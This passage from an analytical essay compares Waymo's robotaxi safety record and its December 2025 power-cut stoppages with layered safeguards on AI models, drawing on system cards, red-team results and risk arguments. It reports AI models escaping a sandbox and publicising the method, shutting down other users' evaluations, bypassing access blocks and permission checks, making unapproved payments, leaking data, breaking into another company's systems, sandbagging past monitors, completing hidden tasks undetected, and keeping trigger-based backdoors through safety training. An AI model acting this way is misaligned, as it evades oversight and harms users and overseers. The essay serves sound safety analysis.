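The comparison is more careful than most. It counts Waymo's crashes regardless of fault, and it gives more weight to human crashes in the parts of each city where Waymo drives most. The methods have passed peer review, and anyone can download the data. The human figures for serious injuries come from police records and aren't corrected for unreported crashes, which if anything makes Waymo look slightly worse. But Waymo did most of the research itself, and the benchmark includes drunk drivers and people in old cars. In a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles,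 still under peer review when Waymo cited it, Waymo's cars had 90% fewer injury claims than human-driven vehicles from model years 2018 to 2021.

Quartz (2026) reports two of the objections that analysts have raised. The cars drive only on city roads that Waymo has mapped in advance, and the worst crashes are too rare to learn much about from the data. Waymo accepts that it has not driven far enough to test its record on deaths. If human drivers had one fatal crash per 100 million miles on these streets, they would be expected to have 2.7 over Waymo's distance, and an equally dangerous fleet would have none about 7% of the time. Even a record with no fatal crashes would therefore be weak evidence that Waymo's cars are less deadly. The published rates also leave out freeways.

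The reduction in injury crashes depends on how Waymo's passengers would otherwise have travelled. If they would have taken a bus or walked, Waymo has added miles of driving instead of making them safer. Its injury crash rate is about 18% of the human rate, so its service reduces these crashes if more than about 18% of its miles replace miles that a person would have driven. That seems very likely for a taxi service, even counting the miles the cars drive empty.

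The crash figures also can't include harm that happens without a crash, which made up most of the reported harm in the power cut.

### San Francisco in the dark

A fire at a PG&E substation cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, nearly a third of the utility's customers in the city. Traffic lights went out across whole districts. Waymo had programmed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, as human drivers should. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals successfully that day. But the cars sometimes sent requests for staff to confirm that it was safe to go. The power cut produced so many requests at once that the staff fell behind, and some cars waited in traffic for answers.

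Waymo reported 1,593 stoppages in a filing with the state's utilities commission, quoted in The Voice of San Francisco. City officials described these stoppages as lasting at least two minutes. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, writes that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but the figure counts stops, and one car could stop several times. Waymo had only a little over 2,500 cars in all its cities at the time, so the number of stalled cars was probably lower.

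Staff had to retrieve vehicles by hand at least 63 times. At least three robotaxis obstructed emergency services. One delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, and others blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. Dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, according to testimony reported in KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*, and emergency staff once waited on hold for 53 minutes. Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026) describes the mayor texting Waymo's co-chief executive at 5:46 p.m. about a car blocking a fire engine. Waymo paused its service at about 6 p.m., and at 8:24 p.m. the co-chief executive told him that the places he had reported were clear.

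### Why so many cars stopped together

Every car followed the same rule of stopping to ask when it met a broken signal, and all the cars depended on the same group of people for an answer. The rule is sensible for a single car on an ordinary day. Waymo had introduced it as a precaution early in its service, and it had worked in smaller power cuts.

A queue for human help can grow quickly once requests arrive faster than staff can answer them. Suppose the staff can answer 100 requests a minute and normally receive 20. If a power cut raises the number to 150, the backlog grows by 50 every minute. After 20 minutes, 1,000 cars are waiting, and a new request waits ten minutes for an answer. At 90 requests a minute, there would be hardly any backlog. Staff who cope well with a small power cut may therefore not cope with a city-wide one.

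Stanford CIS, a law-school centre that studies technology, noted that some of the stopped robotaxis were also blocking others, and that such a jam may be hard to clear if remote staff deal with each car separately. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, called the episode an operational management failure rather than a fault in the cars' software, according to Fortune (2025). Waymo relied on remote staff as its backup, but had too few of them for a day when many cars needed help at once. Similarly, at Fukushima Daiichi, a single tsunami could reach most of the backup generators.

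Staged release would not have prevented this, because it protects against faults in something new, and Waymo's rule was old. The new condition was the loss of traffic lights, which affected hundreds of cars on the same afternoon. Finding that kind of weakness requires a rehearsal, such as simulating the whole fleet in a city without traffic lights, with the real number of staff on duty.

### Whether the harm outweighed the savings

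San Francisco is the best place to make the comparison. According to Waymo's figures, its cars have 0.37 fewer serious-injury crashes per million miles there than human drivers. They have driven 82.4 million miles in the Bay Area, which implies roughly 30 fewer crashes with a serious injury or death. Even if each of the three known obstructions had led to serious harm, the total would be far below 30. The jams also delayed thousands of people, and other delays may have gone unrecorded, but only a large number of unrecorded injuries would reverse the result. On present evidence, Waymo's service has reduced total physical harm in the city, and the power cut was not a catastrophe.

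An earthquake could cut the power, damage roads and overload the phone network on a day when many more people need ambulances. After the San Francisco outage, Koopman told Reuters that regulators would be "derelict" if they did not require proof that robotaxis could handle an earthquake. In the same report, published by Cyprus Mail as *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), Missy Cummings of George Mason University called for federal rules on remote operations, including a backup for the remote staff.

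### What Waymo and the regulators did next

Waymo updated all its cars with information about power cuts, so that they would cross dark junctions with less hesitation. It also trained more hotline staff and set up a system to handle the most urgent problems first. Fewer requests should mean shorter queues, but only in the kinds of emergency Waymo's engineers have anticipated. At a hearing in March 2026, the company apologised to the city's supervisors but declined to tell them how long the disabled cars had blocked traffic, how many remote staff it had for each car, or when it would have more capacity.

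San Francisco can't regulate robotaxis, because that power belongs to California's Department of Motor Vehicles and Public Utilities Commission. In January 2026, as part of a review of its rules, the commission asked companies and public bodies how the stoppages had affected police and fire services, according to a filing by the city's transport agency (SFMTA, 2026). In July, after traffic jams on Independence Day, the city took its complaints to Washington (DiFeliciantonio, 2026, *San Francisco is taking its Waymo worries to Washington*).

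In August the commission let Waymo expand across the Bay Area and Los Angeles and begin service in Sacramento and San Diego (Sinkewicz, *Waymo gets regulatory approval to scale up robotaxi service across California*, 2026). In November the motor vehicles department ordered the company to stop driving on the state's freeways, calling it an "imminent hazard". Waymo said the order followed encounters with construction zones on Highway 101 (KTVU, *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'*, 2026). Neither decision contradicts the crash record, which covers only surface streets.

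GSMinfo, a Ukrainian technology site summarising an investigation by Fast Company, reports that Waymo now has more than 4,000 cars and provides about 500,000 paid rides a week, and that San Francisco now fences the cars off from large events. The fleet is at least 50% larger than it was at the time of the power cut. If each car still sent help requests as often, the staff would have to grow by the same proportion to keep the queue from getting worse. Waymo has not published the staffing figures that outsiders would need to check whether it has.

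## AI safeguards: what they stop and what gets through

CrowdStrike's sensor and Waymo's cars are defences made with software, but companies that build general-purpose AI models also need defences around the models themselves. A model that can repair a program can also help someone attack one, and a model that works unsupervised can do damage that nobody asked for. Developers therefore use several safeguards together, and some now publish detailed measurements of how well they work.

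### The layers

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of research on the risks of general-purpose AI, describes more than a dozen kinds of safeguard. Most of the safeguards that protect a model in use belong to four layers.

| Layer | What developers do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Safety training | Reward answers that human raters approve of, and train the model to refuse harmful requests | Good behaviour may not carry over to new situations |
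| Filters | Check requests and answers with a separate program, and block harmful ones | Some attacks get past them, and they need extra computing power |
| Monitoring | Look for misuse or deception in users' requests, the model's internal activity or its written reasoning | Some misuse is hard to detect, and the reasoning can mislead |
| Isolation | Run the model in a closed environment, or sandbox, where it can't act directly on the outside world | The model can do less useful work |

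Attacks on these safeguards succeed less often than they used to, but still at a fairly high rate. Developers combine layers so that one can stop what another misses, a strategy called defence-in-depth. The survey's glossary defines it as several layers of "independent" safeguards, but developers have published little evidence about whether real layers are independent.

### What the filters stop

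Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 to the public in September 2026. The company offers the same model with looser filters, called Mythos 5.1, only to customers it has vetted. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that, with its safeguards off, the model wrote working attacks on known flaws in the Firefox browser in 245 of 250 trials, although the test left out some of the browser's own protections.

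The safeguards work in two steps. A small detector, called a probe, reads the model's internal activity during every conversation and passes on anything related to cybersecurity. A separate language model then examines those conversations, and its output is combined with the probe's to decide whether to block them. On most of Anthropic's products, an older and weaker Claude model answers the blocked request instead. Anthropic concludes that Fable 5.1 gives attackers no more help than the older model does.

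The filters block a harmful request only if the probe passes it to the second model and the second model also recognises it as harmful. If each step missed 1% of the harmful requests that reached it, about 2% would get through, more than with either step alone. The design can still work well because the probe can flag requests very broadly and leave the second model to clear the harmless ones.

The filters caught essentially all the examples in Anthropic's own set of harmful cybersecurity requests. Outside testers had little more success against them:

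- Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests on the model, and got no complete working attack from Fable 5.1 alone. In four sessions its testers did end up with one, with the help of a weaker model that supplied the critical steps.
- 10a Labs ran more than 6,700 prompts and got nothing that an attacker could use as a weapon.
- Gray Swan ran an automated attacker on 100 harmful questions and 100 questions with both defensive and offensive uses. It got useful answers to two, both of the mixed kind.

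Letting through none of 100 harmful questions is a good result, but a filter that lets through 3% on average would achieve it about one time in 20. The filters also block some harmless work. Fable 5.1 interrupts defensive programming much less than its predecessor did, but more than Anthropic's less heavily guarded models do.

### Fewer broken rules

Filters mostly guard against people who misuse a model. Safety training also has to stop a model from breaking rules by itself, for instance when it works as an agent, using tools and taking many steps without supervision. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, in tests run without the filters and monitors that OpenAI uses in its products.

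| What the model did | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Looked for a way past a warning or access block | 64% | 19% |
| Tried to get past an automatic reviewer's refusal | 5% | 0% |
| Attacked a planted target outside its task | 55.4% | 0% |
| Followed improper instructions on a message board | 52% | 0% |
| Caused harm in office tasks, such as unapproved payments or data leaks | 18.8% | 3.4% |

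In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI built the planted-target test after that break-in. It wrote the tests that include warnings and automatic reviewers after Astra's training had finished, so Astra can't have learned the answers in training.

OpenAI changed much more than one kind of training between the two models these figures compare, from the data Astra learned from to the grading of its work, so the size of the improvement can't be credited to any single safeguard. Astra still made unapproved payments in 6.8% of the office tests that gave it the chance, and leaked data in 4.3%.

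The improvement looks smaller in ordinary work. OpenAI also simulated how Astra would have handled more than 54,000 programming tasks from its staff. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour there as Sol, whereas its failure rate in the office tests was 82% lower. OpenAI designs its tests to provoke bad behaviour, so progress on them may exaggerate progress elsewhere.

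A model may also recognise that it is in a test and behave better than it otherwise would. If Astra had recognised half of the office tests and behaved perfectly in those, its overall failure rate of 3.4% would mean a rate of 6.8% in the tests it didn't recognise. Nobody knows what fraction it recognised. OpenAI lists this problem among its reasons for caution, and warns that a test with no failures doesn't show that a model will respect every limit in real use.

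Monitoring could catch what tests miss, but it became harder with Astra. OpenAI found that the model had more control over its written reasoning than Sol and was less likely to put incriminating information in it. When OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a test on purpose, monitors could fail to notice. Anthropic got similar results when it tested whether Mythos 5.1 could carry out hidden side tasks while being monitored. The model finished them undetected in 13.9% of attempts when it could reason first and in 22% when it couldn't.

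These models had been instructed to hide, and neither company reports that its model regularly did so unprompted. But between Sol and Astra one layer improved while another weakened, so the 0% results in the table make the gain in the whole system's safety look larger than it was.

### Good behaviour that depends on the setting

The same model can be much safer in one product than in another. Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 with its filters off, both with the user's message alone and with the user's message plus the standing instructions that Anthropic adds on claude.ai, its consumer website.

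| Result | No standing instructions | With claude.ai's instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless replies to harmful requests | 94.67% | 99.53% |
| Harmless replies to single child-safety requests | 99.90% | 99.98% |
| Long child-safety conversations that stayed appropriate throughout | 84% | 100% |
| Harmless requests wrongly refused | 0% | 0.34% |

The model's instructions cut its failure rate on harmful requests from 5.33% to 0.47%, but also caused a few wrong refusals. Businesses that build their own products on the model write their own instructions, so they may not get the same protection. Anthropic graded strictly, and many of the failing replies discouraged the harm but still gave too much practical detail.

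The instructions can also hide a decline. Without them, Fable 5.1 had a lower harmless rate than its predecessor's 96.94%, but with them the two models were level.

Within a single setting, the model handled nearly all child-safety requests properly when they were asked on their own, but it went wrong at some point in 16% of long conversations on the subject. A long conversation also gives it more chances to fail. Anthropic's reviewers noticed that the model sometimes relaxed a limit it had set earlier, which a test made of single questions would have missed.

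More training doesn't necessarily remove a fault that depends on context. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) cites an experiment in which Evan Hubinger and colleagues built language models that misbehaved only when a particular trigger appeared. Three standard kinds of safety training, even in combination, could leave the hidden behaviour in place. The experiment shows that a model can pass its safety training and keep a fault that the training never brought out. Because the researchers planted the fault deliberately, the experiment doesn't show how often such faults arise by accident. The London Avenue floodwalls in New Orleans had a similar weakness, which appeared only when a gap opened beside the wall.

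### Ten failures a day

A safeguard that fails once in a million uses will fail ten times a day on average if it is used ten million times a day. If each failure costs $1,000, the loss is about $3.7m a year, which a large company can budget for. A day without any failure would come about once in 60 years, so the staff who handle failures would stay in practice. These losses are like the small floods in a town without a levee: the people harmed need help, but the losses are not a catastrophe.

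Misbehaviour that developers describe as very rare can still happen many times a day. Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of Mythos 5.1 and found that the model worked around safety filters or permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of the monitored outputs. In each case the model seemed to be trying to finish the user's task. At ten million outputs a day, a rate just under 0.01% would mean almost 1,000 cases daily.

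A rare failure becomes a catastrophe in one of two ways. The first is that the stakes are very high. Suppose a safeguard fails 3,650 times a year, and each failure costs $1,000 except for one in a million, which costs $10bn. The chance of a $10bn loss is about 0.4% a year, and it adds $36.5m to the expected annual loss, ten times as much as all the routine failures together. In almost every year, the count of failures would look the same as it would without that risk.

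Failures can also happen all at once. A change to a model or its filter reaches every user at the same time, as CrowdStrike's faulty file reached millions of computers. If a fault causes 10,000 failures on one day in a thousand and none on the others, the average is still ten a day. But there is a 69% chance of a whole year with no failures, and when the fault does occur, 10,000 people need help on the same day. Most tests measure the average failure rate, which is the same for this safeguard as for one that fails ten times every day.

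### Forecasting the worst request

Tests usually contain hundreds or thousands of requests, while a popular model answers far more. Testing will probably miss a behaviour that appears once in a million answers, which will then appear on the first day of use. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, developed a way to estimate such behaviour before it appears. It uses extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample.

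A model's answers vary, so a request that it nearly always refuses may still produce a harmful answer occasionally. For each test request, the researchers estimated the chance p of a harmful answer, even if that chance was tiny. They then turned each chance into a score:

score = −ln(−ln p)

The score rises with p. For the most dangerous requests, the scores tend to follow a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the number of requests. The researchers fitted a line to the ten highest scores in the test and extended it to the number of requests expected in use.

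Suppose the most dangerous of 100 requests has a one in a million chance of getting a harmful answer, and the most dangerous of 1,000 has a one in 10,000 chance. Extending a line through those two points gives an estimate of the chance for the most dangerous request in a larger set.

| Number of requests | Chance of a harmful answer to the most dangerous one |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
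| 10,000 | About 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | About 1 in 60 |
| 1,000,000 | About 1 in 15 |

Someone who sent the first 1,000 requests and read one answer to each would almost certainly have found nothing wrong.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude models with requests about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 requests to predict how dangerous the worst request among 10,000 to 90,000 would be. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low, which is the worse mistake for a developer, 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the requests instead of the most dangerous ones. Most of these tests measured the chance that the model would produce one particular harmful sentence, because that is quick to calculate. A smaller trial with a broader definition of harm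 also gave fairly accurate forecasts.

The forecast depends on which requests are in the test, just as the slope of the Dutch line through old tide records depended on which storms it included. The method assumes that requests in use are of the same kind as those in the test, but attackers change their requests when the old ones fail, and customers find new uses for a model. The researchers also checked forecasts only up to about a thousand times the size of the test, but a billion requests is a million times the size of a 1,000-request test.

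The method forecasts how often a failure will happen, but not how much harm each failure would do or whether another layer would stop it.

### Layers that fail together

To show why independence matters, Dung and Mai consider ten layers of safeguards that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten fail together once in 10 billion times. If they always coincide, all ten fail together 10% of the time, and nine of the layers add no protection.

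Real layers probably fall somewhere in between. For two layers that each fail with probability p, the chance that both fail is

p² + ρp(1 − p)

ρ (rho) is the correlation between the failures, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always happen together. p² is the chance that both layers fail if their failures are unrelated, and the rest is the extra chance from shared causes. If each layer fails 1% of the time, even a small correlation substantially raises the chance that both fail.

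| Correlation | Both layers fail | Roughly |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.01 | 0.02% | 1 in 5,000 |
| 0.1 | 0.11% | 1 in 900 |
| 0.5 | 0.5% | 1 in 200 |
| 1 | 1% | 1 in 100 |

Even a correlation of 0.1 between the two layers' failures makes a joint failure 11 times as likely as if they failed independently. That correlation could arise if one harmful request in 1,000 were of a kind that defeats both layers, and the layers failed independently on the rest. A test of 100 requests would have a 90% chance of including none of that kind.

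A less reliable safeguard layer can add more protection than a more reliable one if its failures are less correlated with those of the existing layer. If the existing layer fails 1% of the time, adding a layer that fails independently 5% of the time gives a joint failure rate of 0.05%. Adding a layer that fails only 1% of the time, but whose failures have a correlation of 0.1 with the existing layer's, gives 0.11%.

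Dung and Mai compared seven ways of making a model safe, nearly all of them kinds of training, against seven conditions that might defeat them, to find out which techniques share weaknesses. The same five conditions could defeat all three of the techniques that need the fewest resources. Six of the seven techniques could fail because a model applies what it learned in training in a dangerous way elsewhere. Dung and Mai call these judgements exploratory, and they did not measure any correlations. They left out monitoring and testing, which they consider promising additions because they work differently.

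OpenAI's office tests contain a hint of such overlap. OpenAI ran them again with a written policy that told the model when to stop and ask the user for approval. The policy cut Sol's rate of harmful outcomes from 18.8% to 8.0%. If it had stopped the same share of Astra's failures, Astra's rate would have fallen from 3.4% to about 1.4%, but it fell only to 3.0%. Data leaks didn't fall. Chance may explain some of this, but the pattern is what one would expect if better training had already prevented most of the failures that the policy could prevent. Multiplying the effects of the training and the policy would have underestimated the remaining failures by half.

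Filters and monitors that use language models may share blind spots with the models they check, especially when one company trains both. For example, Anthropic's main monitor of how its staff use Mythos 5.1 is another Claude model. Isolation depends less on recognising bad behaviour, because a sandbox with no outside connection blocks every message, harmful or not. But sandboxes have flaws too. During external testing, Mythos 5.1 read files outside its sandbox, an incident Anthropic rated low in severity.

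Mythos 5.1 is also better than Anthropic's earlier models at turning software flaws into working attacks, and is among the best Anthropic has tested at completing hidden tasks undetected. Greater ability could therefore weaken isolation and monitoring at the same time. Adding more layers of either would not remove this shared cause of failure. Limits on a model's access, such as which accounts it can use and how much it can spend, would still cap the damage, but *The AI Safety Paradox*, an opinion piece from the Collective Intelligence Project, argues without data that developers skip such limits when a model seems safe.

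## Whether safer AI invites greater reliance and larger failures

If developers loosen the limits on a model because it behaves well, its rare accidents could become worse. In *AI Safety*, the philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024) turned a version of this worry into a general argument against AI safety measures. They present it as a puzzle, in which apparently sound reasoning leads to a conclusion most people will reject, and challenge readers to find the faulty step. The argument later appeared in *Philosophical Studies* (Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, 2025).

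### The doomed rock climber

A climber four feet off the ground asks an onlooker for chalk to improve her grip. The onlooker is certain that the climber will fall before she reaches the top. The chalk will help her get higher, but it won't prevent the fall. She will break a few bones if she falls now and may die if she falls from higher up, so the onlooker shouldn't give her the chalk.

Cappelen and colleagues apply the same reasoning to AI in four premises.

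1. A safety failure will occur.
2. The more powerful people expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse they should expect the world to be.
3. The expected power of AI at its first failure is higher with safety measures than without them.
4. Nobody should do something that they expect to make things worse.

If all four premises are true, people shouldn't make AI safer. The argument allows for some uncertainty. The harm from any one failure may be smaller or larger than expected, but failures that follow greater reliance on AI are still worse on average.

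Cappelen and colleagues don't object to every precaution. Sterilising surgical instruments doesn't make them more dangerous over time, whereas chalk lets a climber go higher, where a fall is worse. By this test, a levee resembles chalk if people build houses behind it. That comparison is an inference, because Cappelen and colleagues don't mention levees.

In this argument, a failure is an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths. If the threshold were much lower, such as an unapproved payment by an office agent, the first failure would already have happened and no safeguard could postpone it. With the higher threshold, it is much less certain that a failure will ever happen. The early failure that the argument prefers would also kill thousands of people, so it is not comparable to a few broken bones.

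### Whether failure is certain

Cappelen and colleagues reply to optimists who deny that failure is certain. They argue that making disasters rarer isn't enough, because later disasters will be worse. Safety would have to improve faster than the danger grows, and they give three reasons to doubt that it will.

Their term "bottlenecking" means that every safeguard depends on something fallible, such as the engineers who write it, the regulators who set the rules or the switch that cuts the power. They conclude that reliability has a hard cap. If so, the yearly chance of failure can't fall below some minimum, and failure is certain eventually, though it may take a long time.

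| Yearly chance of failure | Within 100 years | Within 1,000 years | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% every year | 63% | Over 99% | Certain |
| 0.01% every year | 1% | 10% | Certain |
| 1% in the first year, then halving every year | 2% | 2% | 2% |

If the chance of failure is 0.01% each year, a failure is certain eventually, but there is a 99% chance of getting through the next century without one. Van Dantzig likewise accepted that the sea could exceed any dike and still thought dikes worth building.

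A failure that is probably far off can still carry a large expected loss if the potential damage grows quickly. If the chance of failure halves every year while the damage doubles, the expected loss is the same each year, so the total keeps growing. Cappelen and colleagues suspect that the damage from AI has no maximum, since a powerful system could do worse things than kill everyone. They concede that if there is a maximum, the argument applies only until AI is powerful enough to cause that much damage.

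The perfection barrier is the claim that each further gain in safety is harder than the last. Hitting a bullseye that covers a tenth of a dartboard can be more than ten times as hard as hitting the board, whereas causing damage takes no precision. Not every defence follows this pattern. By Wemelsfelder's figures for the Dutch coast, each extra 0.7 m of dike height cuts the chance of the sea exceeding the dike by a factor of ten, however small that chance already is. Cappelen and colleagues offer no data on which pattern AI safeguards follow.

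Equilibrium fluctuation is an objection to the hope that AI itself will improve safety as fast as it becomes more dangerous. The argument is that if safety and danger are evenly matched, random changes will sometimes put danger ahead, and the later this first happens, the greater the disaster. This conclusion depends heavily on the two being evenly matched. If safety starts five steps ahead and its lead is equally likely to grow or shrink by one step each year, the lead is certain to disappear eventually. If the lead instead has a 60% chance of growing each year, the chance that it ever disappears is only about 13%.

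In a related debate, critics have also challenged the premise that failure is certain. One defends the possibility that AI will become extremely powerful but people will succeed in aligning it with human values, preventing catastrophe. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne replied in *Philosophy of AI* that, among other difficulties, AI systems will form goals that conflict with those of humans.

Another objection is that the argument applies only to measures that let the development of more powerful AI continue, and not to proposals to halt it. Cappelen and colleagues accept that their conclusion might support a ban on some AI research or restrictions on computer hardware.

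### First failures and total harm

The reply called holism is that safety measures may make the first failure worse but still reduce the total harm. In the example town, the levee makes the first failure about ten times worse but halves the expected annual loss, as long as nobody builds behind it. Without the levee, the next flood would be a small one about 95% of the time and would cost $19m on average. With the levee, the next flood to get in would cost $200m.

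Cappelen and colleagues describe a similar case themselves. A terrorist plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000, and somebody can save only the village. Saving the village is clearly right, even though it makes the first successful attack much larger. They reply that AI is different because nobody can be sure the later disasters will happen regardless. An early disaster might make the later ones less likely, and a good safety record might attract investment that brings the final catastrophe sooner.

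The disagreement is therefore about how an early failure affects later behaviour. An early fall is worth having only if it makes the climber stop or climb more carefully. If she recovers from her broken bones and climbs as before, the fall has only added to her injuries.

Other holists think a serious first failure would teach people more than a mild one. Cappelen and colleagues answer, in their climbing analogy, that if chalk makes one climb worse, it makes every climb worse. They admit they have no decisive reply to someone who thinks one serious fall would end climbing for good. Their reply to a holist who expects the benefits of AI to outweigh even a final catastrophe is that a system able to cure cancer could also create a horrific virus.

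Mitigation means accepting that failures will happen and limiting the damage, like putting a net under a climber. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that it will be enough for AI, because the people who design the mitigation are fallible too, and damage is much harder to undo than to cause. They also say that mitigation could make things worse just by making the timing of failure less predictable. If the damage from a failure grows with the square of the time before it happens, a failure in year 10 does 100 units of damage, while one that is equally likely in year 5 or year 15 does 125 on average.

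The argument has an exception for handles fixed to the rock, which make a fall less likely and give the climber something to grab on the way down. Armour on a levee and limits on what an AI agent can spend or delete work in a similar way. The argument is therefore strongest against safeguards that make a system more useful without limiting the damage it can do.

### What would have to be measured

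The condition for the levee town can be adapted to AI, where a safeguard may reduce large failures as well as small ones. Call the yearly cost of small failures without the safeguard S and that of large ones L. The safeguard leaves a fraction a of the small losses and a fraction b of the large ones. If people respond by relying on the system g times as much, the expected annual loss rises only if

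g > (S + L) / (aS + bL)

Reliance here means the number of tasks multiplied by the harm a failure in each could do. If the safeguard removes all the small losses and none of the large ones, average losses rise under the same condition as for the town. If small and large failures cause equal losses each year, and the safeguard stops 90% of the small losses but none of the large ones, reliance has to grow to more than about 1.8 times its original level before average losses rise. If the safeguard also stops half of the large losses, the threshold is about 3.3 times.

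Developers routinely measure *a*, but they know much less about *b* because large failures are rare. The growth term, *g*, is the hardest to measure because it counts only the growth that the safeguard caused, as with building behind a levee.

### How users' reliance changes

Better protection sometimes leads people to take more risks, which is called risk compensation. The best data on how reliance on AI agents grows comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. At the start of 2026, it asked users by default to approve each action, but they could let it act without asking.

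Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that users with fewer than 50 sessions automatically approved all the agent's actions in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newcomers. A turn is a stretch of work that ends when the agent stops or the user stops it.

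Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise the agent, with newcomers approving each step and experienced users watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* is more sceptical, pointing out that experienced users grant the agent much more freedom but don't intervene much more often. The figures can't show which view is right, because a turn without an interruption could mean close attention or none. Anthropic also notes that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more correction anyway.

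The users may not be typical either. The data covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published it in February 2026, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have been more willing to trust the agent from the start.

Other figures also suggest growing trust. The longest turns, about one in a thousand, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. The increase was steady across model releases, which suggests that it came partly from users getting used to the agent and not only from better models. The longest turns then became somewhat shorter, and the typical turn stayed at about 45 seconds throughout. Among agents that Anthropic's customers had built, a person was involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones. Both percentages are upper limits, because Anthropic's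 method sometimes counted a person as involved when none was.

None of this measures g, because the figures show reliance growing with experience, not in response to a safeguard. Anthropic could measure g by giving a random group of users a stronger safeguard and checking whether they handed over riskier work than other users.

### What human approval was worth

Less human approval matters only if the approval was catching problems. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who knew researchers were evaluating them but not on what. In each session, the researchers replaced one permission request with an obviously dangerous command.

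The testers caught 143 of the commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic's automatic check, auto mode, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. People stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this decline "approval fatigue". Users approve 97% of the requests they see. Nearly all of these requests are harmless, much as most tsunami warnings in Japan precede small waves.

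People missed 86% of the harmful commands and the automatic check missed 11%, so switching to the check would increase the harm only if reliance grew nearly eightfold. Anthropic reports that business customers who use auto mode produce about 25% more code changes. If reliance grew by only that much, the harm would fall by about 84%.

The real benefit may be smaller. Auto mode also encourages people to leave the agent running for hours, perhaps on more important work, which the number of code changes doesn't reflect. Anthropic wanted to make auto mode the default, and the testers had less to lose in a test environment than developers do with their own code. Anthropic also studied real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among these, 6.3% of manually approved sessions contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of auto mode sessions. But users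 chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

Human approval may also add little as a second layer. The testers had caught only six of the 116 commands that the automatic check missed, compared with about 16 if the two had failed independently. The commands that the check missed seem to have been harder for people to spot as well. All users also share the same check, so a type of command that it misses could get through everywhere, whereas tired human reviewers make different mistakes from one another.

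Even so, auto mode is a poor example of the levee effect, because the dangerous reliance came before the better safeguard. A quarter of interactive sessions already started with permission checks switched off, so for many users the alternative to auto mode was hardly any check at all.

### A better-behaved model with more risk

In April 2026 Anthropic gave a limited group of customers access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview. In the system card, Anthropic called it the best-aligned model it had released "by a significant margin", meaning the one whose behaviour best matched what its developers intended. Anthropic also judged that the model probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any it had released.

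Anthropic compared two mountain guides to explain how a safer model can pose more risk. An experienced guide is more careful than a novice, but clients hire her for harder climbs and she can take them to more dangerous places, so they may be in more danger with her. Similarly, a more capable model can do more damage when it misbehaves. It often solves problems in ways that are harder for users to follow, and users have more reason to let it work unsupervised.

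Anthropic's staff saw some of this themselves. In one test, they told an early version to escape from a sandbox and send a message to the researcher in charge. It did both, and the researcher found out from an unexpected email. The model had posted details of its method on several public websites without being asked. When asked to end one evaluation, another early version also shut down every user's similar evaluations.

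Nearly all of the few dozen significant incidents, including all the most severe ones, involved early versions. These versions were already less prone to unwanted actions than the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, but Anthropic found that the remaining failures tended to have more dramatic consequences.

Anthropic also wrote that it had found Mythos Preview unusually reliable and well aligned, and had "accordingly" come to use it widely, often with more access and less human contact than earlier models. By its own account, then, Anthropic relied on the model more because it was reliable, although it doesn't give a figure for the increase. The company became more careful in other respects. For the first time, it kept a new model out of its staff's programming agents until it had completed a 24-hour round of alignment tests.

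The comparison with guides differs from the levee effect because clients choose the experienced guide mainly for her skill, and Anthropic likewise attributes the extra risk to the model's greater abilities and the new uses they allow. If staff would have used an equally capable but less well-aligned model almost as much, better alignment simply reduced the harm. Anthropic didn't compare use of two such models, and doing so would be hard because the same training may have improved both capability and alignment.

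Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) rates the overall risk as "very low, but higher than for previous models". By September, when it released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic had raised its rating of catastrophic alignment risk to "low" because reports of how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests had made it less certain. Both ratings are the company's judgements, not measured frequencies.

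### Small failures as warnings

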